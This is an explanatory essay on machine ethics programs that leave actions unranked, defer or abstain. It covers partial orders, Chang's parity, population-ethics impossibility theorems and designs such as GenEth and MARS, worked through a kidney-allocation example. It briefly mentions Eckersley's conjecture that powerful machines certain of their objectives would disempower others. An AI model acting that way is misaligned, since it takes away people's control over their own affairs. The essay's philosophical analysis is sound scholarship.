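# Machine ethics systems that abstain, defer or report that actions cannot be ranked

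## What does it mean for a machine not to rank two actions?

Machine ethics is the study of programs that reason about right and wrong. Many of these programs rank the available actions by some moral standard, then carry out or recommend the one that comes first. A designer can also let a program leave two actions unranked, in which case it withholds a verdict, passes the case to a person, or shows what is contested. The meaning of that result depends on why the ranking is missing.

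Take an invented case, of a kind that experimenters have put to both people and language models. A hospital has one donor kidney and two compatible patients. Ana would gain about 15 years of life from a transplant and has waited two years for one. Ben would gain about 9 years and has waited six. A program that compares "give it to Ana" with "give it to Ben" could return any of four outputs:

- it names a winner, say Ana;
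- it declares a tie, meaning that the two actions are exactly as good as each other;
- it answers "I cannot rank these";
- it refers the case to the hospital's transplant committee.

A referral can accompany any of the other three, since a program may have ranked one patient first and still need a doctor's signature. A tie and a missing ranking are easier to confuse, because in both cases the program ranks neither patient above the other.

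### Complete rankings and partial orders

The notation a ≽ b means "a is at least as good as b". Action a is better than b (a ≻ b) when a ≽ b holds and b ≽ a does not. The two are equally good (a ~ b) when both hold, and unranked when neither holds.

An ordering is transitive if a ≽ b and b ≽ c together guarantee a ≽ c. It is complete if, for every a and b, at least one of a ≽ b and b ≽ a holds. A complete ranking, which many authors call a total ordering, has both properties. A partial order keeps transitivity and gives up completeness, so it ranks some pairs consistently and leaves others unranked. (Mathematicians usually reserve "partial order" for orderings without ties and call the version with ties a preorder. The looser sense is handier for actions.)

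Suppose the hospital's rule puts one patient ahead of another only if she does at least as well on both years gained and years waited, and better on at least one. Ana would gain more years and Ben has waited longer, so the rule leaves them unranked. A third patient, Cal, would gain 14 years and has waited two. The rule puts Ana ahead of Cal, so it forbids passing her over for Cal, but it leaves Ben and Cal unranked. Ana is thus ahead of Cal even though both are unranked with Ben, which could not happen if being unranked meant being equal.

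Anyone can complete this ordering by choosing how much a year of waiting counts relative to a year gained, but it is then complete only because of that choice. If each counts for one point, Ana scores 17, Cal 16 and Ben 15. If a year of waiting counts for two, Ben scores 21, Ana 19 and Cal 18.

### How two early designs rank

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that learns how to weigh duties from ethicists' verdicts. Each action gets a list of whole numbers, one per duty, showing how far it satisfies or violates that duty. In the paper's driving example, the duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. In one case, a driver keeps drifting out of lane with nothing ahead, and the car can take control or leave the driver alone. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving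 the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). The ethicist prefers taking control, so the program stores that difference as a positive example and the same list with the signs reversed as a negative one.

Learning begins from a rule that holds for every pair in both directions, which Anderson and Anderson read as "all actions are equally preferable". The program then raises minimum thresholds on the differences until the rule rejects every negative example and still accepts every positive one. After six driving cases the rule prefers one action to another if any of these conditions holds:

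- it does at least one point better on lane-keeping, on preventing collisions, or on preventing harm;
- it does at least one point better on the speed limit and at most one point worse on harm;
- it does at most one point worse on each of lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and harm.

The program is meant to sort actions into groups ordered by preference, with actions in the same group counting as equal. Five ethicists each answered 28 questions across four domains, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. The test favored the program because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched, and 60% of the questions came from the training cases.

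Anderson and Anderson wrote that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. In their design, though, the people who choose where to deploy the system apply this limit, and the learned rule itself cannot report that a case is contested.

The other early design starts from a fixed order of principles. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, built an agent that picks among plans and proved that it executes the most ethical one available, to the best of its beliefs. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, restate the definition of an ethical policy as a pair ⟨E, ≥⟩, where E is a finite set of principles and ≥ is a total order, not necessarily strict, on how bad it is to violate each. For an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing, harming people is worst, then harming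 animals, then damaging the aircraft, then damaging property. The agent favours plans whose violations are fewest and least serious. Given an empty field, a public road and a field with people in it, it lands in the empty field, or on the road if the empty field is unavailable. The researchers confirmed this by model checking, which searches every possible run of the program for a violation.

Such a policy does not let the aircraft decline to choose, and an aircraft with a failing engine has to land somewhere. But the same habit appears in a separate robot experiment by Dennis and Fisher's team, where no emergency required it. The team gave their checker every combination of preferences between pairs of tasks. For each pair, the first task was preferable, the second was, or neither was. They took "neither" to mean that the tasks were equally good or bad, so the notation could not record that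 two tasks were unranked.

Recent work still designs systems to reach a verdict. *Formal Raising* (2026) resolves conflicts between ethical requirements through a configurable priority structure. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training a language model on dilemmas that "must force a choice between two duties". A logic solver checked that each duty could be fulfilled alone but not together with the other, and 156 of 185 candidate dilemmas passed. These checks show that the duties conflict, but not that one outranks the other.

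### The small-improvement test

A short argument from philosophy separates ties from gaps. Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices*, traces it to Leonard Savage, who in 1954 used a related test to distinguish preference from indifference, and to Ronald de Sousa, who in 1974 turned it into an argument about options that resist ranking. Her own example is dessert. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Somebody adds whipped cream to the pie, which improves it. You taste again, and the improved pie still does not taste better than the sorbet. Call the pie a, the sorbet b and the improved pie a⁺:

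1. Neither a nor b is better than the other.
2. a⁺ is better than a.
3. a⁺ is not better than b.
4. If a and b were equally good, either could stand in for the other in any comparison, so a⁺ would beat b just as it beats a. By step 3 it does not.
5. So a and b are not equally good.

In the kidney case, suppose a new scan adds six months to Ana's expected gain. Someone who had judged the patients exactly equal must now favour Ana, so someone who still cannot rank them had not judged them equal.

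Chang insists that every step use the same standard of comparison, because otherwise the "improvement" may add something irrelevant, such as a dollar under the plate. Even with a consistent standard, the argument cannot always rule out ignorance. A doctor still waiting for Ben's test results would go on saying "I can't tell" after Ana's extra six months are added, although one patient may have the better claim. Chang uses dessert because the eater is the authority on how it tastes, so ignorance cannot be the explanation. Nobody has that authority over who deserves a kidney. She argues that we can be certain enough for practical purposes in some such cases too, but this extrapolates from the dessert example and is much less secure.

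The test is also useful for programs. When one action is a point better on lane-keeping and another is a point better on preventing collisions, GenEth's printed driving rule holds in both directions, which counts as a tie. If the lane-keeping action is then made two points better on preventing harm to people, it ranks above its original version, but the rule still holds in both directions between it and the other action. By the test, the original two actions were therefore not equal. Anderson and Anderson say that their rule rests on few cases and that more would refine it, so this result concerns one learned rule. It is still a difficulty for a system that treats every two-way result as equality.

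Treating a gap as a tie can also change what a machine does. Badea (2022), in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, objects to the total order that Dennis and colleagues assumed and instead sorts values into layers, where values in one layer need not be equally important. His example is Hal, a diabetic who will die without insulin and can take some from Carla, who is also diabetic. One version of Hal's outlook puts both lives in the top layer and property in the layer below. Taking the insulin promotes Hal's life (+1) and demotes Carla's (−1), and leaving it does the reverse. Under Badea's additive method, the top layer sums to zero either way, so the property layer decides and Hal leaves the insulin. This is how a tie-breaker should work if the two lives balance, but if they are unranked, a minor consideration has decided who lives, which the small-improvement test does not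 justify. Badea offers other methods, including weights within a layer, and leaves the choice to the designer.

### Six reasons for a missing ranking

"Unranked" describes an output and leaves the cause open. The causes matter because they call for different responses.

| Reason | In the kidney case | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Nobody yet knows how long the kidney would last in each patient | More data |
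| Moral uncertainty | The facts are in, but the designers do not know whether total benefit or fairness to those who have waited matters more | More moral inquiry |
| Vague concepts | The rule favours patients in "urgent need", and Ben is a borderline case | A decision about where the boundary lies |
| Incomparability | There is no truth that one action is better or that they are equal | A choice without a comparison behind it |
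| Parity | The actions are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | A choice between comparable options |
| Disagreement | Each committee member has a complete ranking, and the rankings conflict | A vote, or some other procedure |

When a machine cannot rank two actions because of missing facts or moral uncertainty, a true ranking may well exist. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, uses animals to illustrate the difference between factual and moral uncertainty. How much pain they feel is a factual question, and whether it is ever permissible to raise and kill them for meat is a moral one. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, describes moral uncertainty as uncertainty about "the basic principles of morality itself". A factual test, such as a blood test, will not reduce it.

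Neither sort of research can resolve vagueness. If "urgent" has no sharp boundary, no hidden fact settles whether Ben is urgent, and the hospital must draw a line. Some philosophers, including John Broome, explain hard choices in general this way. Chang objects that if it were simply indeterminate what to do, it would always be rational to choose arbitrarily, and hard choices do not feel like that. Her objection will not persuade someone who thinks this feeling is misleading.

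Two options are incomparable when no relation of comparison holds between them. Many authors call such options "incommensurable", but Chang keeps that word for a weaker idea, that two values have no common unit of measurement. For example, no unit measures what an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to your well-being, but the achievement plainly adds more. So a machine without a common scale for two actions may still be able to rank them.

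Parity is Chang's own, contested proposal. She claims that two things can be comparable without one being better or the two being equally good. *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang 2005) summarises her argument by elimination. In some hard cases, which involve neither ignorance nor vagueness, the options are comparable but none of the three usual relations holds, so a fourth must. The claim that the options are comparable at all needs the most support, and *The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002) defends it with what she calls the Chaining Argument. Applied to the kidney, the argument would begin with Dan, who would gain a few weeks and joined the list yesterday. Ana is clearly ahead of him. Dan's case is then improved a little at a time, on one consideration at a time, until it matches Ben's. If no such small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Ana and Ben are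 comparable. This premise resembles the one behind the paradox of the heap, that removing a grain of sand never turns a heap into a non-heap, so critics suspect that vagueness is involved after all, though Chang argues that it is not.

The philosopher Joshua Gert tried to define parity in terms of choice. On his definition, two options are on a par if choosing either is not a mistake and this can remain true even when one is slightly improved. Chang replied that incomparable options fit the same description. If she is right, nobody could tell from a program's choices alone whether it was treating two options as on a par or as incomparable. Chang thinks the difference is that reasons can justify a choice between options that are on a par, but plausibly cannot justify one between incomparable options. Her proposal for machines relies on parity.

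Disagreement is a different case, because each person involved may have a complete ranking. GenEth helps at the design stage by showing whether ethicists disagree about which features are relevant, the degree to which those features are present, or how much weight they should have. A disagreement about degrees may be factual, in which case a vote would be a poor way to settle it.

### Abstaining, deferring and reporting

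A machine that abstains gives no verdict on which action is better, while one that defers passes the decision to a person. Reporting that two actions cannot be ranked goes further than abstaining, because it makes a claim that could be false, namely that neither action is better and they are not equal. Abstaining gives the committee no information about Ana and Ben, but the members can use a report that Ana gains more, Ben has waited longer, and there is no agreed way to weigh benefit against waiting time.

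Events continue when a machine abstains, defers or reports that two actions cannot be ranked. Hooker and Kim make this point in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* against Anderson and Anderson's wish to keep machines out of contested cases, writing that "not making a choice is itself a choice". Dennis and Fisher supply an unintended example. Their team programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, which among other things forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. During a fire at night, people needed light to get out of the house. The designers had given "lights on" a value of −1 for the electricity and "people are safe" a value of +10. Because the lights were a means to the escape, the program ruled the evacuation impermissible, and the people stayed inside. Nobody had entered a preference for that outcome; it resulted from the program excluding the alternative.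 The researchers could not at first agree on how to repair the model.

Deferring to a human is itself an action, and it can be morally wrong. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes an eldercare robot with six possible actions, among them charging its battery, reminding a patient to take medicine, and notifying an overseer. The robot sorts all six by ethical preference and treats the first as best, so it ranks notifying the overseer against the other five. Hooker and Kim work through a similar case, in which a patient declines a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable. Notifying the overseer scores (0, 1, −2) on harm, benefit and autonomy, and leaving her alone scores (0, −1, 2). Anderson and Anderson, following biomedical ethicists, take leaving her alone to be correct. Notifying the overseer is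 wrong here because it overrides a competent person's decision about a minor matter.

The kidney will not keep for long outside a body. If the committee does not answer in time, the kidney goes to whoever the hospital's default rule selects, or it is wasted. A designer who lets the program leave Ana and Ben unranked still has to write that rule.

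## Why not give the machine a complete moral ranking?

A complete ranking would spare the designer that work. If a year of waiting always counts for exactly as much as a year of life gained, the program gives Ana the kidney and nobody needs a default. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not work this way. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, took his premises from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Philosophers there have proved that every complete ranking of such outcomes breaks at least one principle that most people find hard to give up. (He also conjectured that powerful machines with no doubt about their objectives would disempower others, but his theorems do not depend on it.)

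### Four conditions that form a cycle

Eckersley uses two theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, and the simpler one has four conditions. Welfare here means how good a life is for the person living it, and a life with positive welfare is worth living. The populations being compared are alike in every other morally relevant way.

- The Quality Condition requires that at least one population of people who are all equally and extremely well off be at least as good as any population, however large, whose members have lives barely worth living.
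- The Inequality Aversion Condition concerns a group at a high level of welfare and a larger group at a low one. If the larger group is big enough, putting everyone at a given level in between must be at least as good.
- The Egalitarian Dominance Condition compares two populations of the same size. If the first is perfectly equal and its members are all better off than everyone in the second, the first must be better.
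- The Dominance Addition Condition requires that making everyone who already exists better off, while adding people whose lives are worth living, never make things worse.

The conflict is easier to see with an invented scale, on which 100 is a superb life and anything from 1 to 3 is a life barely worth living. Suppose that a million people at 100 is the kind of population the Quality Condition requires, and that a billion people is "big enough" for Inequality Aversion.

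| Population | Who lives in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| w₂ | 1.001 billion people at 3 | 3.003 billion | 3 |
| w₃ | 1.001 billion people at 2 | 2.002 billion | 2 |
| w₄ | the million from w₁, now at 101, and 1 billion others at 1 | 1.101 billion | 1.1 |

The Quality Condition gives w₁ ≽ w₂. Egalitarian Dominance gives w₂ ≻ w₃, because the same number of people have 3 instead of 2. Inequality Aversion gives w₃ ≽ w₄, because w₃ puts everyone in w₄ at a single level between those of w₄'s two groups. Dominance Addition gives w₄ ≽ w₁, because the original million each gain a point and the newcomers have lives worth living. Together these give w₁ ≽ w₂ ≻ w₃ ≽ w₄ ≽ w₁, so by transitivity w₁ is better than itself. Only Egalitarian Dominance requires "better" rather than "at least as good", so without it a ranking could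 meet the other three conditions by ranking all four populations as equally good.

Familiar objectives avoid this cycle by violating one of the conditions that produce it. A machine that maximises total welfare ranks w₂ first and w₁ last, which violates the Quality Condition. Derek Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living is better. A machine that maximises average welfare ranks w₁ first and w₄ last. This violates Dominance Addition, because moving from w₁ to w₄ benefits everyone in w₁ and gives nobody a bad life.

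### Responses that keep the complete ranking

Eckersley considers five responses, four of which leave the machine with a complete ranking. One is to set the theorem aside because present systems make only small changes to the world, so the stakes are low. He replies that the same tensions already exist in bureaucracies and the software that supports them. Britain's National Health Service counts the years of life that a treatment is expected to save, weighting each year by its quality. The US Environmental Protection Agency puts a money value on a statistical life, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. He thinks the impossibility theorems apply to both metrics, and so to any program that implements them. Asking people for feedback helps, but people also miss ethical principles, and they may not question the software enough.

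The theorem does not fully support this reply. Nobody's existence depends on whether Ana or Ben gets the kidney, so the cycle above does not arise in that choice. Eckersley thinks almost any competing goods, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, are likely to produce similar conflicts, and he can point to published impossibility results about fairness in risk scores. But he offers this as a conjecture, and a hospital could reasonably want a proof that applies to its own decisions.

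A designer might also let the machine learn an objective from people instead of writing one down. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a machine infers what people want from what they do. Eckersley thinks this approach is prudent but does not avoid the problem. If the trained network outputs a complete ranking, that ranking violates one of the conditions however the network learned it. The supervisors' answers will also be inconsistent, because someone who accepts all four conditions will express cyclic preferences over a sequence of pairwise questions. He adds that existing systems misinterpret supervisors who do not choose. They treat "I can't say" either as no information or as a sign that the options are about equally good, but the supervisor may be torn between objectives that do not trade off against each other.

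Looking for a better trade-off fails for a similar reason. Suppose the machine scores outcomes by adding total welfare to average welfare multiplied by a constant. With 8 billion people, a constant of 8 billion gives the two terms equal weight. If technology later supports 800 billion people, the average contributes only a hundredth as much as the total, so it barely affects the score. Eckersley argues that no fixed constant can sensibly weigh a total against an average. More elaborate schemes, such as an imagined parliament in which ethical theories vote, face the same difficulty in another form. The theorem also applies to any scheme that produces a complete ranking, because it restricts the ranking itself, however it was produced.

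The remaining option is to give up one of the conditions deliberately. Eckersley cites Michael Huemer, who defended the Repugnant Conclusion in 2008, and there is much to be said for that position. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, restates the theorems in the form "these conditions together imply some version of the Repugnant Conclusion". In that form, the proof above is an argument for the conclusion from three plausible premises. In a 2021 forum discussion of the philosopher Elliott Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* (2021), the economist Dean Spears asked people to stop writing as if a satisfactory theory had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Thornley agreed that a theory implying it can be satisfactory, although the paper proves an impossibility theorem of its own.

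Arrhenius (2011) argues in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* that accepting the Repugnant Conclusion does not remove the paradox, because one version of it requires only that a theory avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is a weaker demand. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that a population containing any number of people in torment, plus enough people with lives barely worth living, is better than a population of very happy people. Someone who is content to add up welfare will accept this too, so Arrhenius's reply makes Huemer's position harder to accept but does not refute it.

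Eckersley himself objects that building one answer into a machine would be irresponsible, given so much uncertainty and no political consensus on which condition to give up. The disagreement is real, and *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius, 1999) cites authors who would instead reject the principle that adding lives worth living makes nothing worse. But Eckersley's objection concerns what designers may impose on other people, not which ranking is true, and it would lose its force if a legitimate public body chose a ranking after open debate.

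### Leaving links of the cycle open

Eckersley prefers to respond by building uncertainty into the objective itself. One way is to make the objective a partial order, which leaves some of the required comparisons unranked. He calls a condition "uncertainly satisfied" when it requires x ≽ y and the machine leaves x and y unranked rather than ranking y above x.

Suppose the conditions require w₁ ≽ w₂ ≽ … ≽ wₙ and also wₙ ≽ w₁, with at least one of these comparisons strict. Eckersley proves that a designer cannot leave just one of the comparisons open and keep all the others.

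1. Suppose the machine leaves only wₙ and w₁ unranked and satisfies every other requirement.
2. Then w₁ ≽ w₂ ≽ … ≽ wₙ holds, and transitivity gives w₁ ≽ wₙ.
3. But then the machine has ranked w₁ and wₙ after all, which contradicts step 1.

A cycle has no natural starting point, so the same argument applies whichever single link the designer tries to leave open, and the designer must therefore leave at least two open.

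Two open comparisons are also enough to break any single cycle. Removing two links leaves two separate chains, and transitivity then implies no ranking between them. In the example, the designer could leave open the comparison between w₁ and w₂, which the Quality Condition supplies, and the one between w₄ and w₁, which Dominance Addition supplies. The machine still ranks w₂ ≻ w₃ ≽ w₄, but it leaves the small, flourishing population w₁ unranked against all three. It therefore never outputs the Repugnant Conclusion or its denial. Arrhenius had earlier considered a more drastic view, on which moral theory gives no answers about the cases in such a cycle. Eckersley's result shows that most of the comparisons can stay. But his minimum applies to each cycle separately, and the four conditions generate cycles for populations of many sizes, so a working system might need a great many open comparisons.

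### Spreading probability over complete rankings

The other way to build in uncertainty is to keep each ranking complete and give it a probability. For any two outcomes a and b, the machine then has a credence that a is better and a credence that b is better, and these sum to one, such as 70% for a and 30% for b.

Choosing a complete ranking at random does not remove the conflict either. If n required comparisons form a cycle, at least one of them fails with probability 1/n or more. No complete ranking can meet all n requirements, so each ranking violates at least one. The probability that a requirement fails is the sum of the probabilities of the rankings that violate it. These n sums count every ranking at least once, so they total at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more.

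Eckersley reaches the same bound by a route that shows why an even spread does best. Suppose each of the first n − 1 comparisons holds with probability z. They all hold together with probability at least 1 − (n − 1)(1 − z), and whenever they do, transitivity makes the last one fail. Raising z makes the first comparisons safer and the last one riskier. The worst of these risks is smallest when

1 − z = 1 − (n − 1)(1 − z),

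which gives z = (n − 1)/n and a chance of failure of 1/n for each.

An example with three options shows this. Suppose the conditions require a over b, b over c and c over a, and the orders a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b each have probability 1/3. The first and third orders put a over b, the first and second put b over c, and the second and third put c over a. Each requirement therefore holds with probability 2/3 and fails with probability 1/3, which is exactly the bound.

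Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, gave the same three orders to three voters and observed that a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. A machine that turns each 2/3 probability into a plain verdict produces the same cycle, so it has to keep the probabilities and decide from those. The probabilities do not help much here, because each option comes first in one order and so has a one-third chance of being best. Eckersley suggests choosing at random among options that are likely enough to be best, or asking a person when no option leads by a set margin.

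For the four populations above, the bound is 1/4. To reach it, the designer would have to give a probability of one quarter to a ranking that puts w₃ above w₂. That is uncomfortable, because it means doubting that a billion people are better off at 3 than at 2. Anyone who is certain of Egalitarian Dominance can spread the risk over only three conditions, so the bound rises to 1/3.

Probabilities over complete rankings make most sense if one of those rankings is correct and nobody knows which. Eckersley justifies them this way, though he allows that the correct ranking may be unknowable. A partial order does not require a correct complete ranking, so it can describe someone who knows all there is to know and still finds neither option better. Eckersley's probabilities also give 0.5 to two options that are exactly equal, so a value of 0.5 could mean either a tie or evenly balanced doubt.

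For a machine that has to act, the probabilities are more flexible than a partial order because they support many decision rules. When a partial order leaves actions unranked, Eckersley's options for the machine include doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action. "None of these options are ideal", he writes, though he expects some to be workable in particular applications.

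### Agreed values without agreed weights

A separate argument applies directly to the kidney case because it does not require populations of different sizes. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Kangyu Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, considers machines that must serve several values with no precise exchange rate between them. If no single set of weights is correct, an alignment method that works by supplying the correct weights cannot get started. Wang calls this the blockage problem.

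Wang asks us to imagine a panel of ethics experts who agree, with certainty, on which values matter and how to combine them. They might still agree that several precise formulas are permissible and that none is the right one, and they might all call a particular choice hard. A machine with one formula would select a best option, contrary to the judgment of every expert on the panel. Neither a vote nor more moral inquiry would help, because the experts already agree and are certain.

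The same method applies to the kidney case. If a year of life gained counts for one point and a year of waiting for k points, Ana scores 15 + 2k and Ben scores 9 + 6k. Suppose the experts agree that any k from 1 to 2 is permissible. Ana then scores higher than Ben if k is below 1.5, and Ben scores higher if k is above 1.5. Cal scores 14 + 2k, one point less than Ana whatever k is, so the experts can all agree that Ana comes before Cal. A program that fixes k at 1.4 puts Ana ahead of Ben by 0.4 of a point, but that result reflects the programmer's choice of k rather than any expert's judgement.

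Wang finds this pattern in existing engineering. The planner of a self-driving car commonly scores each candidate path with a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, and engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. "The scalarisation is pragmatic, not normative", Wang writes, meaning that nobody defends the weights as a fair way to distribute risk. Researchers studying liver allocation in the United States instead simulated hundreds of policies and recorded deaths, regional differences in access and how far organs travel under each. They discarded every policy that another one matched or beat on all these measures, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Each policy ranks patients completely once its parameters are set, so policymakers decide how to trade off the measures once, in advance, rather than for each patient.

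Pure utilitarians avoid the blockage problem, as do those who follow John Rawls in ranking principles in strict order of priority, because their theories have no weights to choose. Wang regards both views as exceptions that are unpopular in work on AI ethics. Someone who believes that a correct k exists will also reject the story and say that the experts are all certain of something false. Wang claims only that such a panel is conceivable. That is enough to show that a ranking could be missing for reasons other than disagreement or uncertainty, but not that actual hospitals lack one for this reason.

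Parfit's work gives some independent support for looking at values rather than population size. He first proposed that a difference in the number of people makes outcomes only imprecisely comparable, an idea Arrhenius (2016) examined in *Population Ethics and Different-Number-Based Imprecision*. After reading the criticism, Parfit attributed the imprecision to conflicts between values instead. Arrhenius points out in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that this kind of imprecision can also arise when the number of people stays the same.

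### What an open comparison gives up

If the Quality Condition requires w₁ to be at least as good as w₂, a machine that leaves them unranked violates it. The proof of the cycle assumes only transitivity and the four conditions, not completeness, so a partial order cannot satisfy all four conditions either. Thornley makes the same point about the theorem in the 2021 paper, which also does not assume completeness.

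Rejecting a complete ranking can also mean rejecting a moral principle, as Parfit's response to the Repugnant Conclusion shows. Start with a population of very well-off people and, at each step, lower everyone's welfare slightly while adding a great many people. If every step is an improvement, transitivity leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than the first. Parfit answered that neighbouring populations are at most "imprecisely equally good". This relation is not transitive, so the last population can still be worse than the first. Arrhenius notes that this means rejecting the principle behind the steps, that enough extra people always make up for a slight loss. Parfit can keep a weaker principle, on which the larger population is imprecisely as good. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*,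 blocks the conclusion by holding that a range of populations in the sequence are on a par. She gives up the same principle, but unlike Parfit she need not hold that some levels of welfare are so good that no number of slightly worse lives could outweigh them.

So the honest defence of open comparisons is that they weaken conditions and do not reverse them. At first sight even this is a poor bargain, since a complete ranking can escape the cycle by breaking one condition while a partial order must leave two links open. The wording of Dominance Addition narrows the gap. In the version Eckersley uses, the addition must not make things worse, and an outcome that is unranked against the original is not worse than it. A designer who opens that link keeps the condition to the letter and fails only one other. (Arrhenius elsewhere states a stronger version, on which the addition makes things better.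 An open link would fail that one.)

It also matters which comparisons the designer leaves unranked. The one covered by Egalitarian Dominance, between w₂ and w₃, is a bad choice, because a machine that picks between them at random will leave a billion people worse off half the time, for nobody's benefit. The one covered by the Quality Condition is a much better choice, because philosophers also struggle to rank a million flourishing people against a billion with barely tolerable lives.

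### Are hard choices only ignorance?

Epistemicism is the view that every hard choice has a right answer, even if we have failed to find it. If that were true, the case for gaps would look different. Wang rejects the view using the case of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his mother. The choice seems just as hard even if the student has perfect forecasts of what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him. Parfit held that some imprecision comes from ignorance, but he said in a lecture quoted by Arrhenius that the rest is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". His example was whether Einstein or Bach achieved more.

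These cases show only how the choice seems, which an epistemicist can accept. Even with perfect forecasts of the consequences, the student might not know how much a mother's happiness should weigh against a small contribution to a war. Wang describes epistemicism as a minority position and does not argue against it. The impossibility theorems do not refute it either. They show that the four conditions cannot all be true, which is what we would expect if one of them were false and we could not tell which. Moberger argues in *Impossible Ethics* that such results support neither scepticism about our moral judgement nor the view that there are no objective moral facts.

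A designer can, up to a point, avoid taking sides on whether a correct ranking exists. If one exists and nobody knows it, giving a machine a single fixed ranking still overstates what anyone knows, and Eckersley's probabilities describe the situation accurately. The epistemicist's view matters more for what should happen afterwards. On that view, an open comparison calls for further inquiry, and it would be a mistake for the machine to mark it as permanently unanswerable.

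### Does every choice reveal a ranking?

Some economists would say it is pointless to talk about gaps in the machine's ranking, because the machine has to act and its action shows what it prefers. In the theory of revealed preference, a shopper prefers three apples and four oranges to five apples and two oranges if she buys the first basket when she could also have afforded the second. By the same reasoning, a program that sends the kidney to Ana ranks her first, whatever label it prints beside her name.

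Wang replies that this inference assumes what it is supposed to establish. The theory starts from complete preferences, so it cannot represent incomplete ones. Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, found neither city better and picked one, or started without a preference and formed one by thinking it over, and a single trip doesn't show which.

Ignoring the difference can lead machines that learn from choices to draw false conclusions. Suppose a committee cannot rank Ana and Ben, tosses a coin and gives Ana the kidney. A program that treats the choice as a preference will infer that 15 + 2k is greater than 9 + 6k, so k is below 1.5. It will then apply that limit to every later pair of patients. The committee never held that view about waiting time, but the program could not learn this from more coin tosses unless someone also recorded how the committee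 decided.

The objection is right that a program has a policy if it gives the kidney to the patient with more years to gain whenever it finds two patients unranked, and that people like Ben lose under that policy every time. The hospital still has to defend the policy, even when the program labels the patients unranked. But the label lets the hospital know that the policy decided the case, rather than a judgement about who has the better claim.

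## How can a machine represent actions it cannot rank?

A program that stores a single number for each option cannot represent two options as unranked, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. To represent unranked options, a designer can instead store the ordering itself, a set of weightings, a range of values for each option, or a set of probability assignments.

To see what each of these can express, suppose a hospital must adopt one of five policies for allocating kidneys. Each policy has a score out of 10 for welfare and another for fairness. A panel of experts agrees that welfare should have a weight w between 0.4 and 0.6 and that fairness should have the rest, but it does not regard any particular value in that range as correct. A policy's overall score is w × welfare + (1 − w) × fairness.

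| Policy | Welfare | Fairness | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| E | 7.5 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Policy A favours patients like Ana, who have many years to gain, and B favours patients like Ben, who have waited longest. C is a compromise, D is a worse compromise, and each of E's scores is half a point lower than A's. A scores higher than B when w is above 0.5 and lower when w is below 0.5, so A and B are unranked.

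### Storing the ordering itself

The simplest method is to list which policies beat which. Suppose one policy beats another when it scores higher at every permitted weight. Then A beats E, and A, B, C and E all beat D. The other five pairs are unranked. Without the experts' range, the program could rank one policy above another only when the first did at least as well on both scores and better on at least one. It would rank just two of the ten pairs, A above E and C above D.

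Such lists grow quickly, since a thousand options make 499,500 pairs. In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren describe a related obstacle to building Chang's parity into machines. A program can work out who is taller from each person's height, but they argue that parity can't be worked out from a separate score for each item because it is not transitive. The training data would therefore have to mark which pairs are on a par. They also warn against sorting items into ranks, because one rank could hold both equal items and items on a par.

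Badea's system, MARS, cannot distinguish values that are equal from values that nobody can rank. It orders values by layer, which makes being unranked transitive, so if u is unranked with v, and v with x, then u is unranked with x. An ordering with that property has the same structure as a complete ranking with ties.

MARS then compares actions by a rule that the designer selects. Under the additive rule, with welfare and fairness in one layer, A and B each total 10, C and E each total 9, and D totals 6, so MARS ranks neither A nor B above the other. (In the basic version an action can only promote a value, demote it or leave it unchanged, but Badea allows finer scores.) If A's welfare rose from 8 to 8.1, MARS would rank A above B, so by the small-improvement test it had been treating the two as equal. Badea's simplest rule instead compares two actions on the most important value on which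 they differ. He intends it for complete rankings of values, and with two values in one layer it would rank A above B on welfare and B above A on fairness. The last step of MARS is better suited to gaps, because it returns every action that has no other ranked above it and so would keep unranked actions if the earlier steps ever produced any.

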